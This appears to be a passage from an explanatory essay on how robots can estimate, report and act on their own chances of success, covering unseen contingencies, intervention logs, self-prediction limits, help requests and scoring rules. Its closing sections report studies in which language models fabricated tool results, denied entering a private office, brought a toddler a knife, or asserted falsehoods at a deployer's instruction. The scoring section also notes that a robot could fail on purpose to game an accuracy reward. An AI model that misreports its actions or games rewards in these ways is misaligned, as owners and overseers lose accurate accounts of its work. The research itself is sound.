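Such estimates could also help engineers decide where to test. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* uses them to choose among several sources when the aim is to find as many new items as possible. In this example, an extra day of tests in the apartment building would reveal far more than one in the factory.

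The estimate assumes that all tasks are independent draws from the same unknown mixture of conditions. The 40 singletons from familiar homes therefore don't provide a valid estimate for the apartment building, just as a statistical guarantee from old kitchens doesn't hold in a new one. Independence can also fail, as when a power cut exposes hundreds of cars to the same new contingency within minutes. The contingency then appears in the log hundreds of times and never counts as a singleton. A company that sorted its records by car journey would underestimate the chance of the next city-wide event, so it would do better to count days.

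People also have to decide what counts as a new kind. If engineers record a full bin, a jammed bin and a missing bin separately, they will have more singletons than if they record all three as a "bin problem". If broader categories reduced the singletons from 40 to 15, the estimate would drop from 0.4% to 0.15%, although the robot would be no better prepared. Engineers should therefore group cases according to whether the same response works for them.

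Meeting a condition once may also not prepare a robot to handle it again. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good–Turing approach to conditions that a system has met too rarely to handle reliably. If a robot needs at least five examples of a condition, for instance, a type of rack it has seen three times is still a blind spot. The total probability of such conditions indicates how often the robot is likely to lack enough experience. The robot can decline a task when it recognises one of these conditions.

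Above all, the estimate requires an accurate log. If a robot reports a failed task as a success, any new contingency that caused the failure may never appear in the log. According to *Expect the Unexpected* (2021), an article from Ben-Gurion University about robot failures, information on the kinds of failure that robots experience is hard to obtain because companies prefer to appear perfect. Neely advises buyers to ask for a robot's exception log, showing how often the robot stops, what it does then and who notices. With the number of tasks and a description of each exception, a buyer could calculate the Good–Turing estimate in a few minutes.

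The result would not show how serious the next surprise will be, because a rack that sticks and a robot that starts a fire each count as one new kind. The owner therefore has to prepare for general help that people can give without knowing why the robot failed. *Expect the Unexpected* describes a hypothetical 85-year-old woman, Maggie, whose assistant robot stops recognising obstacles in a shopping mall while its diagnostic program finds nothing wrong. The article suggests that the robot could ask Maggie to lead it by the hand, or call a security guard to put her bags in a trolley and store the robot until a technician arrives. Her daughter could also collect them both, if the designers had made the robot light enough to lift into a car.

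## Does a robot's forecast about itself change the outcome?

A robot's forecast about itself can change the outcome whenever someone acts on it. If the robot predicts that it will drop a glass and its owner takes over, the robot doesn't drop the glass, but nobody learns whether it would have. This problem is separate from unforeseen events, because it would arise even in a kitchen where nothing unexpected happened. Self-prediction also has a logical limit, because a machine that can read a forecast of its own behaviour can act differently and make the forecast false.

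### Outcomes that nobody observes

Suppose a robot has 1,000 tasks. It asks for help with 100 of them, and a person answers every request. Of the other 900 tasks, it completes 855 and fails at 45. The owner can count the 45 tasks for which the robot should have asked for help, but can't tell how many of the 100 requests were needless, because the robot might have failed at all of those tasks alone or completed every one. Without any help, it would therefore have completed between 85.5% and 95.5% of the 1,000 tasks.

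If engineers correct only the errors they can see, they will make such a robot ask for help more and more often, because extra requests may prevent visible failures and needless ones are never recorded as errors.

The people who step in often can't tell whether the robot would have recovered without help. In the user study *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), one experienced participant intervened to save time but thought the robot might have corrected itself. Another waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes solved the problem in that time.

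Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with the standard example of bail. Courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime before trial. If the defendant stays in jail, nobody finds out what he would have done if released, so the records show outcomes only for the people whom judges released.

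The problem is worst for cases that people always handle the same way. If a person always takes over when the robot picks up a wine glass, the data contain no unaided attempts with wine glasses, so the robot has to extrapolate from other objects. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that an algorithm's confidence doesn't solve this, because nobody can check its accuracy on cases without outcomes.

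### Training on records of interventions

Missing outcomes can also distort what the robot learns. Suppose the robot asks for help with 50 loads of wine glasses, a person steps in each time, and all 50 end well. If engineers record these loads as successes, the robot's success rate for wine glasses is 100%, and it will stop asking for help. If they record them as failures, the rate is 0%, and the robot will keep asking even after an update makes it good at the job.

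When a task is completed after a person intervenes, the correct log entry is "completed with help, unaided outcome unknown". *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, counts such a task as assisted even if the robot did the last part alone. The survey recommends that logs separate the robot's work from the person's and record what triggered the takeover, what the robot proposed to do, what happened and how the task ended. The purpose of the intervention also matters, because pulling the arm away from a child teaches the robot something different from showing it how to pick up a glass.

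Help may also not improve the result. *Body and Soul* (2026) compared a Xiaomi robot policy's runs of the same tasks with and without supervision by Astra, an AI model. The policy completed 11 tasks alone that it failed under supervision, and Astra had intervened in all 11. In three of them, a corrective grasp missed and the takeover tool kept the gripper closed, so the robot could not try again. These 11 cases don't include tasks that supervision rescued, and some of the differences may be due to chance. But they show that a failure after an intervention doesn't prove that the robot needed one.

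### Ways to recover the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is for the owner to ignore some requests at random and let the robot continue alone. Suppose 70 of the 100 requests concern harmless tasks, such as sorting plastic tubs, and the owner ignores 10 of these. If the robot succeeds at 6 of the 10, the estimated share of needless requests is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 26% to 88%. The owner would have to ignore about 90 requests to narrow the interval to about ten points either way.

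At the earlier figures of 10 minutes per failure and 3 minutes per response, the four failures take 40 minutes and the ten ignored requests save 30, so the experiment adds only 10 minutes. But it provides no information about the 30 requests that involved knives or glass. Even if exactly 60% of the harmless requests were needless, the needless share of all 100 could be from 42% to 72%.

A company with several operators may already have some of the data it needs. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes methods that use differences between decision-makers, such as strict and lenient judges. If requests reach operators at random, and one operator responds at once while another waits 20 seconds, the second operator's records show how often the robot frees itself within 20 seconds, but not what would have happened after a minute.

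Operators could also note whether they think the robot needed their help. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses this approach in neurology, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery anyone observes. Experts estimate the outcomes nobody saw. Asking operators for their judgment takes little effort and doesn't put the dishes at risk, but their estimates can be wrong.

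In a shadow run, the failure detector records its alarms without sending them, and the robot continues. This reveals every false alarm, but nobody prevents the real failures, so shadow runs are suitable only where failures have minor consequences. In a safer version, a person can take over while the policy keeps generating movements that the robot does not carry out. Engineers can then see where the policy's movements differed from the person's, but not how the policy's own attempt would have ended, because the person has already changed the scene.

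A simulator can show what happens with and without an intervention. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the complete state of the robot and its surroundings every few steps, then restarted from those points 128,340 times. From each point, they either let the policy continue or first ran a fixed recovery routine, in which the arm paused, released what it held if necessary, and drew back. They studied 66 failed runs of one policy in detail. In 14 of them, the policy would probably have succeeded at least half the time if it had continued from some earlier point. When the recovery routine was also available, the number rose to 34. For a deliberately weakened version of the policy, however, the routine reduced the number from 50 of 51 failures to 43.

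Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated when stopping and restarting after an alarm saves work. They measured work in resets, where one reset is the work of clearing up and preparing a new attempt. One detector raised an alarm when the arm had stopped making progress. Stopping a failing run at that point saved only about 0.09 resets, because the run would have needed a reset anyway. Stopping a run that would have succeeded added about 1.24 resets, including the replacement attempt. About 14% of runs failed, and the detector caught 88% of them. The alarms would therefore have saved work overall only if they interrupted fewer than 1.0% of successful runs, but they interrupted 7.25%. Even a detector that raised alarms without delay would have saved work in the two main tests only if its false-alarm rate stayed below 2.0–3.3%.

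These limits depend on how serious failures and false alarms are assumed to be. Robots in the study failed only by running out of time, so stopping early saved little. More serious failures would justify more false alarms, as in the earlier dishwashing example.

An owner can't restore a real kitchen to an earlier state, so *WhatIf* (2026) uses a learned world model to infer the physical conditions of a failed attempt and replay it with different actions. The method distinguishes failures that another action would have prevented from unavoidable ones. Engineers could replay interventions in the same way, but if the model wasn't trained on locking racks, its replay of one will be wrong too.

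### Forecasts that change the success rate

A robot's forecast can hide an outcome, but it can also change the success rate it is supposed to predict. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of traffic forecasts, where a warning of a jam can send drivers elsewhere and prevent the jam. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), such forecasts can be self-defeating or self-fulfilling.

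Suppose a robot succeeds at 95% of tasks when its owner watches and 70% when she doesn't. The more confident the forecast, the less often she watches. If she watches 40% of the time after a forecast of 60%, 20% of the time after a forecast of 80%, and so on, the success rate after a forecast p is:

success rate = 0.70 × p + 0.95 × (1 − p) = 0.95 − 0.25 × p

A forecast of 95% would be too high, because she would hardly ever watch and the robot would succeed at only about 71% of its tasks. A forecast of 76% would be exactly right, because she would watch 24% of the time and the robot would succeed at 76% of its tasks.

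The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this kind of influence made economic forecasts invalid. Later scholars replied that a correct forecast exists whenever the outcome changes continuously with the forecast, as it does in this example.

If the owner follows a strict rule, there may be no forecast that matches the resulting success rate. Suppose she watches the robot whenever its forecast is below 80%, and it succeeds at 95% of tasks when watched and 70% when not. Any forecast below 80% is then too low, and any forecast of 80% or more is too high. The robot can still appear well calibrated if it forecasts 79% for a random 40% of tasks and 80% for the rest, because 80% of all tasks then succeed, although neither forecast is accurate.

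Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is always possible in a formal sense, no matter how the predictions influence events. But he shows that accurate predictions are often undesirable. For example, suppose an owner cancels every task that a robot forecasts has less than a 20% chance of success. A robot that always forecasts 0% would be perfectly accurate, because all its tasks would be cancelled and it would never complete any.

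### A machine that does the opposite

The extreme case is a machine built to do the opposite of whatever prediction it receives. *Self-Prediction* (Oldenquist, 1967) describes one that reads a prediction of x or y from a punched card and then does the other. Every prediction fed into the machine is therefore wrong, however much the forecaster knows. An observer who sees which card went in can still predict correctly what the machine will do, if she keeps her own forecast secret from it.

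This is called a diagonal argument, after a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor used in 1891. It doesn't require free will or unlimited computing time. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) proposes an experiment in which a controller runs a forecasting program on a description of the experiment itself. The program predicts which of two detectors a photon will reach, and the controller then sends the photon to the other one. The program has a fixed deadline, so the controller can always wait for its answer. Making the forecasts random doesn't make them more accurate, because the controller reads each forecast before acting.

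### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The best-known result of this kind is Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. We could then write a program D that uses H to predict whether D itself will stop, and then does the opposite. H would be wrong about D, so H can't exist.

By Rice's theorem, any non-trivial property of what programs compute is also undecidable (*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, 2025). A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. No general method can therefore determine, for example, whether an arbitrary robot program will ever output the command to open the gripper.

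The theorem doesn't rule out answers about particular programs, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) notes. For example, a program that only closes the gripper will never open it. The theorem also concerns programs with no limit on time or memory. According to *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026), if a program must finish within a fixed number of steps and has a limited number of possible states, checking every case can in principle settle the question. A program that controls a dishwashing robot and must finish within an hour meets these conditions, but there are too many possible camera images to check every case in practice.

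This is consistent with the diagonal argument, because a program that checks every case needs more time than the programs it checks. None of those programs could run it and still finish within the time limit.

Both theorems also cover only programs, and even a complete analysis of the robot's program would not reveal how much soap is on the next plate.

### Popper, MacKay and Wolpert

In 1950, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that no physical predictor can fully predict itself. One of his reasons was that a complete description of the predictor would have to include the act of producing that description, so it would never be up to date. He also used Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of formal systems, as Izolda Takács recounts in a defence of his conclusion. This second argument concerns whether a machine can answer certain mathematical questions about itself, which a dishwashing robot never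 has to do. Popper later added that nobody can predict decisions that will depend on knowledge they don't yet have. This applies to robots, since a robot cannot predict a decision that depends on what it learns when it first tugs on a new rack.

The brain researcher Donald MacKay considered a scientist who can describe a person's brain completely. *Man as a Mechanism* (MacKay, 1960) examines what happens when the person reads the description. If it concerns his breathing, the scientist can allow for the effect of reading it and find a version that stays correct, much like the 76% forecast above. But if it covers the part of the brain that will store the description, believing it would change that part and make the description out of date, so it can be correct only as long as the scientist keeps it to himself. *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (MacKay, 1970) calls such statements true for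 onlookers but not for the person concerned.

Storing a forecast also changes the robot's memory, but this matters only if the stored forecast affects the task. For example, having the number 0.76 in memory does not make a plate slip more easily.

The physicist David Wolpert (2007) gave the most general version of this argument in *Physical limits of inference*. He defines an inference device as anything that someone can set up to answer yes-or-no questions about the world, whether by predicting, observing or remembering. He proves that for every such device, there is something it cannot reliably infer. The proof uses a question whose correct answer is always the opposite of the one the device gives. For example, if someone asks a robot "Will your answer to this question be no?", both "yes" and "no" are wrong. The result holds for any laws of physics and any amount of computing power.

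He also proves that two devices cannot both infer each other's answers with certainty if people can set them up independently. If they could, someone could set the first to give the same answer as the second and the second to give the opposite answer to the first, which is a contradiction. Two delivery robots that meet in a corridor therefore can't both be guaranteed to predict which way the other will go.

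But Wolpert also shows that for any single quantity, some device can infer it, and he notes that the limits often don't matter in practice. A robot doesn't have to answer every possible question about itself to estimate its chance of succeeding with the dishes.

### How much the logical limits matter for robots

Time limits on real programs remove the obstacle posed by the halting problem and Rice's theorem, but not the one posed by the diagonal argument. To avoid the second obstacle, engineers have to prevent the forecast from affecting the action it predicts. Wani and colleagues propose building this separation into the hardware, so that sensors could still control the current run but the machine's analysis of itself would go only to a log or to later runs. They also stress that the diagonal argument concerns the worst case, and that a forecaster can be accurate on nearly all ordinary tasks.

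Forecasting probabilities can also get around this problem, but it works poorly against a machine that always does the opposite of its forecast. If the machine fails after any forecast above 50% and succeeds after any other, the forecaster can alternate between 49% and 51%. Half of the tasks will succeed, so the forecasts look well calibrated when rounded to 50%, but a forecast of 50% for every task doesn't help anyone tell which ones will succeed.

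A good household robot can make its own forecast wrong by acting on it, even though nobody would build a robot to defy its forecasts for the sake of it. For example, if the robot predicts that it will drop a glass, it puts the glass down. Preventing the robot from acting on its forecasts would avoid this paradox, but it would also remove much of the benefit of self-assessment.

A robot can forecast what will happen if it carries on without help. Suppose it predicts that it will drop a glass, so it stops. The forecast isn't wrong, because it applied only if the robot continued, but nobody can now observe whether the robot would have dropped the glass. To check such forecasts, engineers need simulations, cases where the robot asks for help and carries on without getting it, or shadow runs, where the forecast is recorded but not acted on.

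## What should a robot say about its own abilities?

A robot that says "I can load the dishwasher" doesn't tell its owner whether it is likely to need her help, whether the job would still count as a success if it chipped a glass, or whether it has ever worked in a kitchen like hers.

A robot can't give a complete report, because it can't list contingencies that its designers, training data and models all leave out. But it can state what its estimate depends on, so that someone who knows the kitchen better can correct the estimate. If the robot says it is assuming that the rack rolls out, an owner whose rack locks can see that the estimate doesn't apply, whereas she would have no reason to mention the lock if the robot said only "90%".

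### What a report should contain

A poor report on a load of dishes might read:

> I'm ready to load the dishwasher, and I'm highly confident that I can do it.

A good report on the same load might read:

> I plan to put the 18 plates and bowls in the rack within 40 minutes, without your help and without breaking any. I have managed this in 170 of 200 loads (85%). My success rate ranged from 70% to 95% across the ten kitchens where I've worked, and yours is new to me. I'm assuming that the rack rolls out freely and that the light stays on. My most likely failure is dropping a wet plate. I have never handled crystal, so I can't estimate how I would do with the two wine glasses, and I'd like you to load those, please.

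The good report states the task and the standard, so the owner can object if 40 minutes is too long. It also makes clear that the estimate is for the robot working alone.

The range comes from the differences between kitchens. With 170 successes in 200 loads, the 95% interval is about 79% to 89%, but that describes the robot's average over the ten old kitchens. If a new kitchen is drawn at random from the same kind of homes, its success rate is equally likely to hold any rank among the eleven, so it has a 9 in 11 chance, or about 82%, of falling between the old minimum and maximum. This is the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, and here it ignores chance variation in each kitchen's measured rate.

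For the wine glasses, the robot should say "I have no estimate" so that the owner knows it lacks experience with them. Any number would mislead, like the 50% that the Nao robot's program gave to untried actions.

A robot depends on far more conditions than anyone would want to hear, so it should mention only those that could well be false in this kitchen and that the owner can check. She can pull on the rack, but she can't check the wrist camera's calibration, so the robot has to do that itself. Even so, the good report takes most of a minute to read aloud. Norton and colleagues recommend speech for short messages that need an immediate response, and a visual display for messages that are complex or that people may want to consult later. The robot could therefore say "Please check that the rack rolls out, and load the wine glasses yourself", and show the rest on a screen.

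The robot also has to revise its report when conditions change. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* gives the example of a search-and-rescue mission, where falling debris can quickly make an earlier forecast out of date. *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices* (Thierauf, Law and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that lowered its estimated chance of fetching the top of a gearbox from 0.96 to 0.0 after its arm twice failed to move on command. In another dialogue, a failed grasp lowered the robot's estimate for grabbing the gearbox top from 0.99 to 0 but left its estimate for driving up to a small gear at 1.0, since driving needs no gripper. The robot could also suggest an alternative, such as scooping up a parts tray that it could not grasp.

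These revisions affect the right tasks, but zero is too extreme unless the robot has found a lasting fault. A gripper that fails once may work on the next try.

### Words and numbers

Numbers express probability more clearly than words because people disagree about what the words mean. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and interpret "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. They also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability for a common event than for a rare one.

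Even "likely" is vague. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) cites a 1967 study in which people took the word to mean 72% on average, and a 1982 study in which the middle half of the answers ran from 55% to 85%. The paper also finds that language models use such phrases differently from people. If a language model controls the robot, engineers should therefore have it state a number instead of choosing its own phrase.

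A robot should give an estimate for each task instead of a general warning. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedged answers made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's advice, but no more accurate. If a robot that carries loads adds "I may be wrong" to every report, its owner can't tell which loads are risky. An overall success rate has the same weakness. McGuirl and Sarter, in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, point out that operators who know only a system's overall reliability find it hard to decide case by case whether to follow its advice.

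### How people respond to the reports

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested whether a robot's report on its own abilities changes what people do. They recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. Participants could switch at any time between driving the robot by hand and letting it drive itself. The map showed only the robot's immediate surroundings and areas it had already explored. Driving into a crater ended the task, and debris pushed the robot off course when it drove itself.

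Participants started each task with 5 points, which counted towards a cash bonus. They lost 5 points for a failure, 3 for giving up, and 0.1 for each step by hand.

To produce a report, the robot simulated the task 100 times, calculated an outcome score much like the doughnut truck's, and converted the score into one of five phrases from "very bad" to "very good". A participant might read that the green robot had "good confidence in navigating to the goal". Each participant did some tasks with reports and some without. For some participants, the program chose the phrases at random, to imitate a robot that assesses itself badly. For some, it also made the robot drive badly by replacing about half of its planned moves with random ones.

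People and robots failed significantly less often with reports from the simulations than with no reports, but participants also gave up more often. Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate and give a Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) of 0.22, but their test statistic and sample size imply about 0.15.

The reports changed how much people relied on the robot. Participants drove more of the route themselves after "bad" or "very bad" than after the other three phrases. They tended to follow the phrases even when they were chosen at random, so an inaccurate report can lead people to rely on a robot at the wrong times.

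Some participants let the robot drive despite a poor report, and Conlon and colleagues suggest investigating whether people are biased towards automation. But this choice may have been sensible. Participants lost 3 points for driving a 30-step route entirely by hand and 5 points for a failure. Even someone who never hit a crater would lose fewer points on average by letting the robot drive, unless its chance of failure was above 60%.

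Reports from the robot's simulations barely changed participants' stated trust. Participants rated the robot's capability and reliability slightly higher when it gave these reports, but the differences could be due to chance. Good driving raised both ratings by about one standard deviation. The abstract of the conference version, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (2022), nevertheless lists increased trust among the results. Researchers testing whether a report works should therefore observe what people do as well as ask how they feel about the robot.

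*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied which parts of a robot's report help people predict the outcome of a task. The 101 participants judged 16 tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator. For each task, they saw a picture of the robot and some combination of four pieces of information: its estimated success rate, its most likely failure, its success rate on a similar task, and a failure that had occurred on a similar task. They rated their confidence and then watched a video of a success or a failure, which the researchers drew at random according to the robot's real success rate. The "estimates" were measured results, so the study shows how people use accurate estimates.

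Only the estimated success rate made people's predictions more accurate, and even then they were right 61.9% of the time. The robots succeeded at about 66% of attempts on average, so someone who always predicted success would have done slightly better. That comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because Sheidlower and colleagues counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure.

People still wanted the other information. The success rate on a similar task was useful to 84% of them, the estimate to 79%, the past failure to 71% and the predicted failure to 63%. Nineteen participants wrote that past results were more or less useful depending on how similar the tasks were, which is a reason for the robot to say what its 200 loads had in common with this one. In a smaller study with 14 people and a real robot, one participant worried that a dropped soup can would damage a tile floor.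 A description of the likely failure can include such damage, which a success rate does not measure.

When participants gave the highest confidence rating, the estimates they had seen averaged only about 76%. People may therefore feel sure of a robot that fails one time in four. The robot can make the risk clearer by adding, "I expect to fail at about five of 20 loads like this."

### Whether the person understood

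Norton and colleagues divide a person's understanding of a robot's report into perception, comprehension and projection, and propose ways to measure each. In one of their examples, a robot says it is unlikely to succeed at retrieving a large screw.

Perception means that the listener heard the message correctly. Researchers can test this by asking her to repeat it, as pilots do with instructions from air traffic control, and counting the differences. Comprehension means that she understood what the message meant. Someone who knows only about small screws may hear every word and still think of the wrong screw. Counting the listener's follow-up questions is a useful way to measure comprehension, because many questions about what the robot meant suggest that its report was unclear.

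Projection means that the person working with the robot can use its report to plan. She might fetch the screw herself, which solves the problem, or stand it upright, which doesn't help if it is too big for the gripper. If the robot explained that "the screw is too wide for me," she would avoid that mistake. To measure projection, researchers can pause the task and ask what she thinks the robot will do next, or observe how she changes its instructions or surroundings.

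Norton and colleagues measure the accuracy of a person's expectations separately from her confidence in them. A clear but false report can make her confidently expect the wrong thing, and testers who asked only whether the report was clear would miss this. For the dishwasher report, testers could ask owners how many of 20 such loads they expect to go wrong. An owner who has understood the 85% should answer about three. Testers could also see whether owners check the rack and put the wine glasses in themselves.

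### When to ask for help

If a person always succeeds when the robot asks, the robot should ask whenever the expected cost of carrying on alone is higher than the cost of asking. With p as its chance of success:

(1 − p) × cost of failure > cost of asking

which means that it should ask when

p < 1 − (cost of asking / cost of failure)

If the penalty is 50 for a failure and 2 for a request, the robot should ask whenever its chance of success is below 96%. In the earlier dishwashing example, with 10 minutes lost to a failure and 3 to a response, it should ask whenever that chance is below 70%.

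An error in the estimate matters only if it puts the robot on the wrong side of this threshold. With costs of 50 and 2:

| True chance of success | Robot's estimate | Does it ask? | Expected cost | Lowest possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 80% | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 99% | No | 5 | 2 |
| 99% | 90% | Yes | 2 | 0.5 |

A robot that estimates its chance of success at 99% when it is really 90% therefore loses 3 more per task than it would by asking. Over 100 tasks, it fails about ten times at a cost of 500, while asking every time would have cost 200. A robot that underestimates a 99% chance as 90% loses only 1.5 per task by asking unnecessarily.

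For a single task, a robot with a range of plausible chances can use the average of that range in the formula. If it has no estimate, as with the wine glasses, it needs a default rule, such as asking before any action that could break something and trying harmless actions without asking.

People sometimes fail too. If the person succeeds with probability h, the robot should ask when p is below h minus the ratio of the two costs. With h at 95%, the threshold falls from 96% to 91%. Asking is worthwhile only when the person is sufficiently better at the task than the robot. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes a similar problem with AI advice. Showing the AI's confidence did not improve decisions because people also struggled with the cases where the AI was unsure.

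People may also ignore a robot's request for help. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021), 140 people did computer maintenance in a virtual office while a mail robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. People ignored 45.3% of the 1,260 requests, declined 21.3% and helped correctly with 29.3%. If every request incurs a penalty of 2 but only 29.3% bring help, and the robot otherwise continues alone, it should ask only when its chance of succeeding alone is below about 86%.

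Earlier research that Nanavati and colleagues cite found that frequent requests annoy people and that badly timed interruptions can make them want to harm the robot. In their own experiment, frequent requests did not significantly change how much people helped when they had free time, but the busier people were, the less they helped a robot that asked often. A robot that considered each person's helpfulness, their workload and its own past requests asked less often than simpler versions and still got more help. The participants had no stake in the robot's job, and one wrote that the robot should ask the employees responsible for it. An owner who wants clean dishes would probably help more often.

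In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested the timing of requests with 20 people who supervised a real four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order while also checking the robot's object detections. In one session the robot never asked for help. In another it followed fixed rules, such as asking when it had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds. In the third it used a policy that had learned, from simulated missions, when the robot was likely to stay stuck and a person was likely to help.

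| | No requests | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Requests per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests that led to help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The robot explored 14% more with the learned policy than with fixed rules, and asked for help about a third less often. Workload was also lower, but the differences in trust could be due to chance, as they could in Conlon and colleagues' study. The participants were mostly novices and did only one kind of task, so the figures may not apply in a kitchen. The experiment tested when the robot should ask for help, but not how it should word the request.

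There is less evidence on forecasts that a robot updates as it works. In a later experiment, 21 people worked with a ground robot that updated its forecasts during an exploration mission. The project's page, *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, lists no results yet.

### Rewarding accurate probabilities

If engineers train a robot's reports with rewards, an accurate probability has to receive a higher average reward than any other answer. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between forecast and outcome doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose a task has a 90% chance of success, and success counts as 1 and failure as 0. A forecast of 90% has an average penalty of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A forecast of 100% has an average penalty of only 0.10, so training would teach the robot to claim certainty.

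Squaring the gap, as the Brier score does, solves the problem. If the true chance is p and the robot states q, the average penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The robot's forecast q doesn't affect the term p(1 − p), and (p − q)² is zero only when q equals p, so the expected score is lowest only when the robot reports the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a strictly proper scoring rule. Another is the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome.

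| Forecast when the true chance is 90% | Plain gap | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.26 | 0.100 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.11 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.100 | infinite |

If a robot succeeds at 90% of its tasks, the Brier score penalises forecasts of 80% and 100% equally on average. But suppose the robot has to ask for help whenever its forecast is below 96%. A forecast of 80% correctly leads it to ask, while a forecast of 100% leads it to try alone, which adds an average loss of 3 units per task. The Brier score misses this difference because it in effect gives equal weight to every possible threshold for asking. When failures are serious and the threshold is close to 100%, the logarithmic score is a better choice because it penalises a robot more heavily for being almost certain and wrong.

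If a robot is rewarded only for the accuracy of its forecast, it could forecast 0%, fail on purpose and get a perfect score. Engineers can prevent this by giving 1 point for success and subtracting the Brier penalty. A robot that accurately forecasts its chance of success, p, then has an expected total of p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises as it gets better at the task.

A proper scoring rule can't help a robot tell hard loads from easy ones if the robot lacks the information to do so. Scoring a prediction also requires knowing how the robot would have done without help, which is unknown whenever a person steps in.

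### Giving failure its own answer

Language models sometimes make up a result when a tool they rely on fails. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tested this with 1,024 questions that a model could answer only by calling a software tool, such as one that looks up an account balance. The tool never returned a usable answer. The study counted a response as dishonest if the model presented a value the tool had not supplied or gave a false reason for not answering.

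Between 10% and 25% of responses were dishonest, depending on the instructions. With a typical set of instructions, 14.10% were dishonest. Under those instructions, no responses were dishonest when the tool returned an explicit error, but 45.3% were when it returned the status "ok" with a blacked-out value.

Sethi and colleagues then told the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering, and to choose FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. The share of dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Telling the model to check the result, without naming a failed state, reduced it only to between 4.5% and 6.5%. The status instruction had a smaller effect with the standard prompts of three widely used agent programs, where it cut dishonesty by a factor of about two to five.

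This is probably because the model now had an acceptable answer other than a value. A robot asked to forecast its own performance could similarly be allowed to answer "I have no estimate", and KnowNo includes "an option not listed here" among the actions a robot can choose. However, every tool call in the test failed, so the results don't show how often the new instruction would make a model report failure after a tool had worked.

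The study also concerns software tools with prepared responses, and most of its results come from one older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so robots may not show the same improvement. But similar silent failures can occur when a language model directs a robot through ready-made skills, as in HomeBody. If the gripper closes on nothing and the skill still returns "ok", the model may report that the robot has picked up the plate. Engineers could have the skill compare the gripper's opening with the plate's thickness and return "failed" if they don't match.

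## How far should people rely on a robot's report about itself?

A robot that has a clear way to report failure can still report "done" when the job isn't done. It may be mistaken, for example because a plate that has slid behind the rack looks from the wrist camera as if it were in the rack. Or it may report "done" even though its own log records that the grasping skill returned "failed". Better sensors may prevent the first kind of error, but they won't help with the second, because the robot already had the right information.

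### A robot that denies what it did

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, Anthropic, December 2026) tested the five latest generally available Claude models in six everyday scenarios, both as written hypotheticals and with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the written hypotheticals but did much worse when controlling the robot, often because they failed to understand their surroundings.

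In one scenario, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In another, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had. A better camera would not have prevented those denials. The 62 include runs in which the model only suspected it had entered, and the accurate answer in those runs would have been "I may have gone in".

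The researchers built the scenarios to provoke failures and warn that the rates don't reflect real-world use. The hundred runs put the rate of denial in that one scenario between about 52% and 71%, but nobody knows how often a household robot would face a similar situation. The experiments show that a current model can misreport its own actions while controlling a robot, and that its good behaviour in text did not predict this.

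Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often complies when a deployer uses the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to tell it to assert something it otherwise identifies as false. A cleaning company that deploys a robot, for example, might want it to tell customers that every job went well.

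### False claims in agents' work reports

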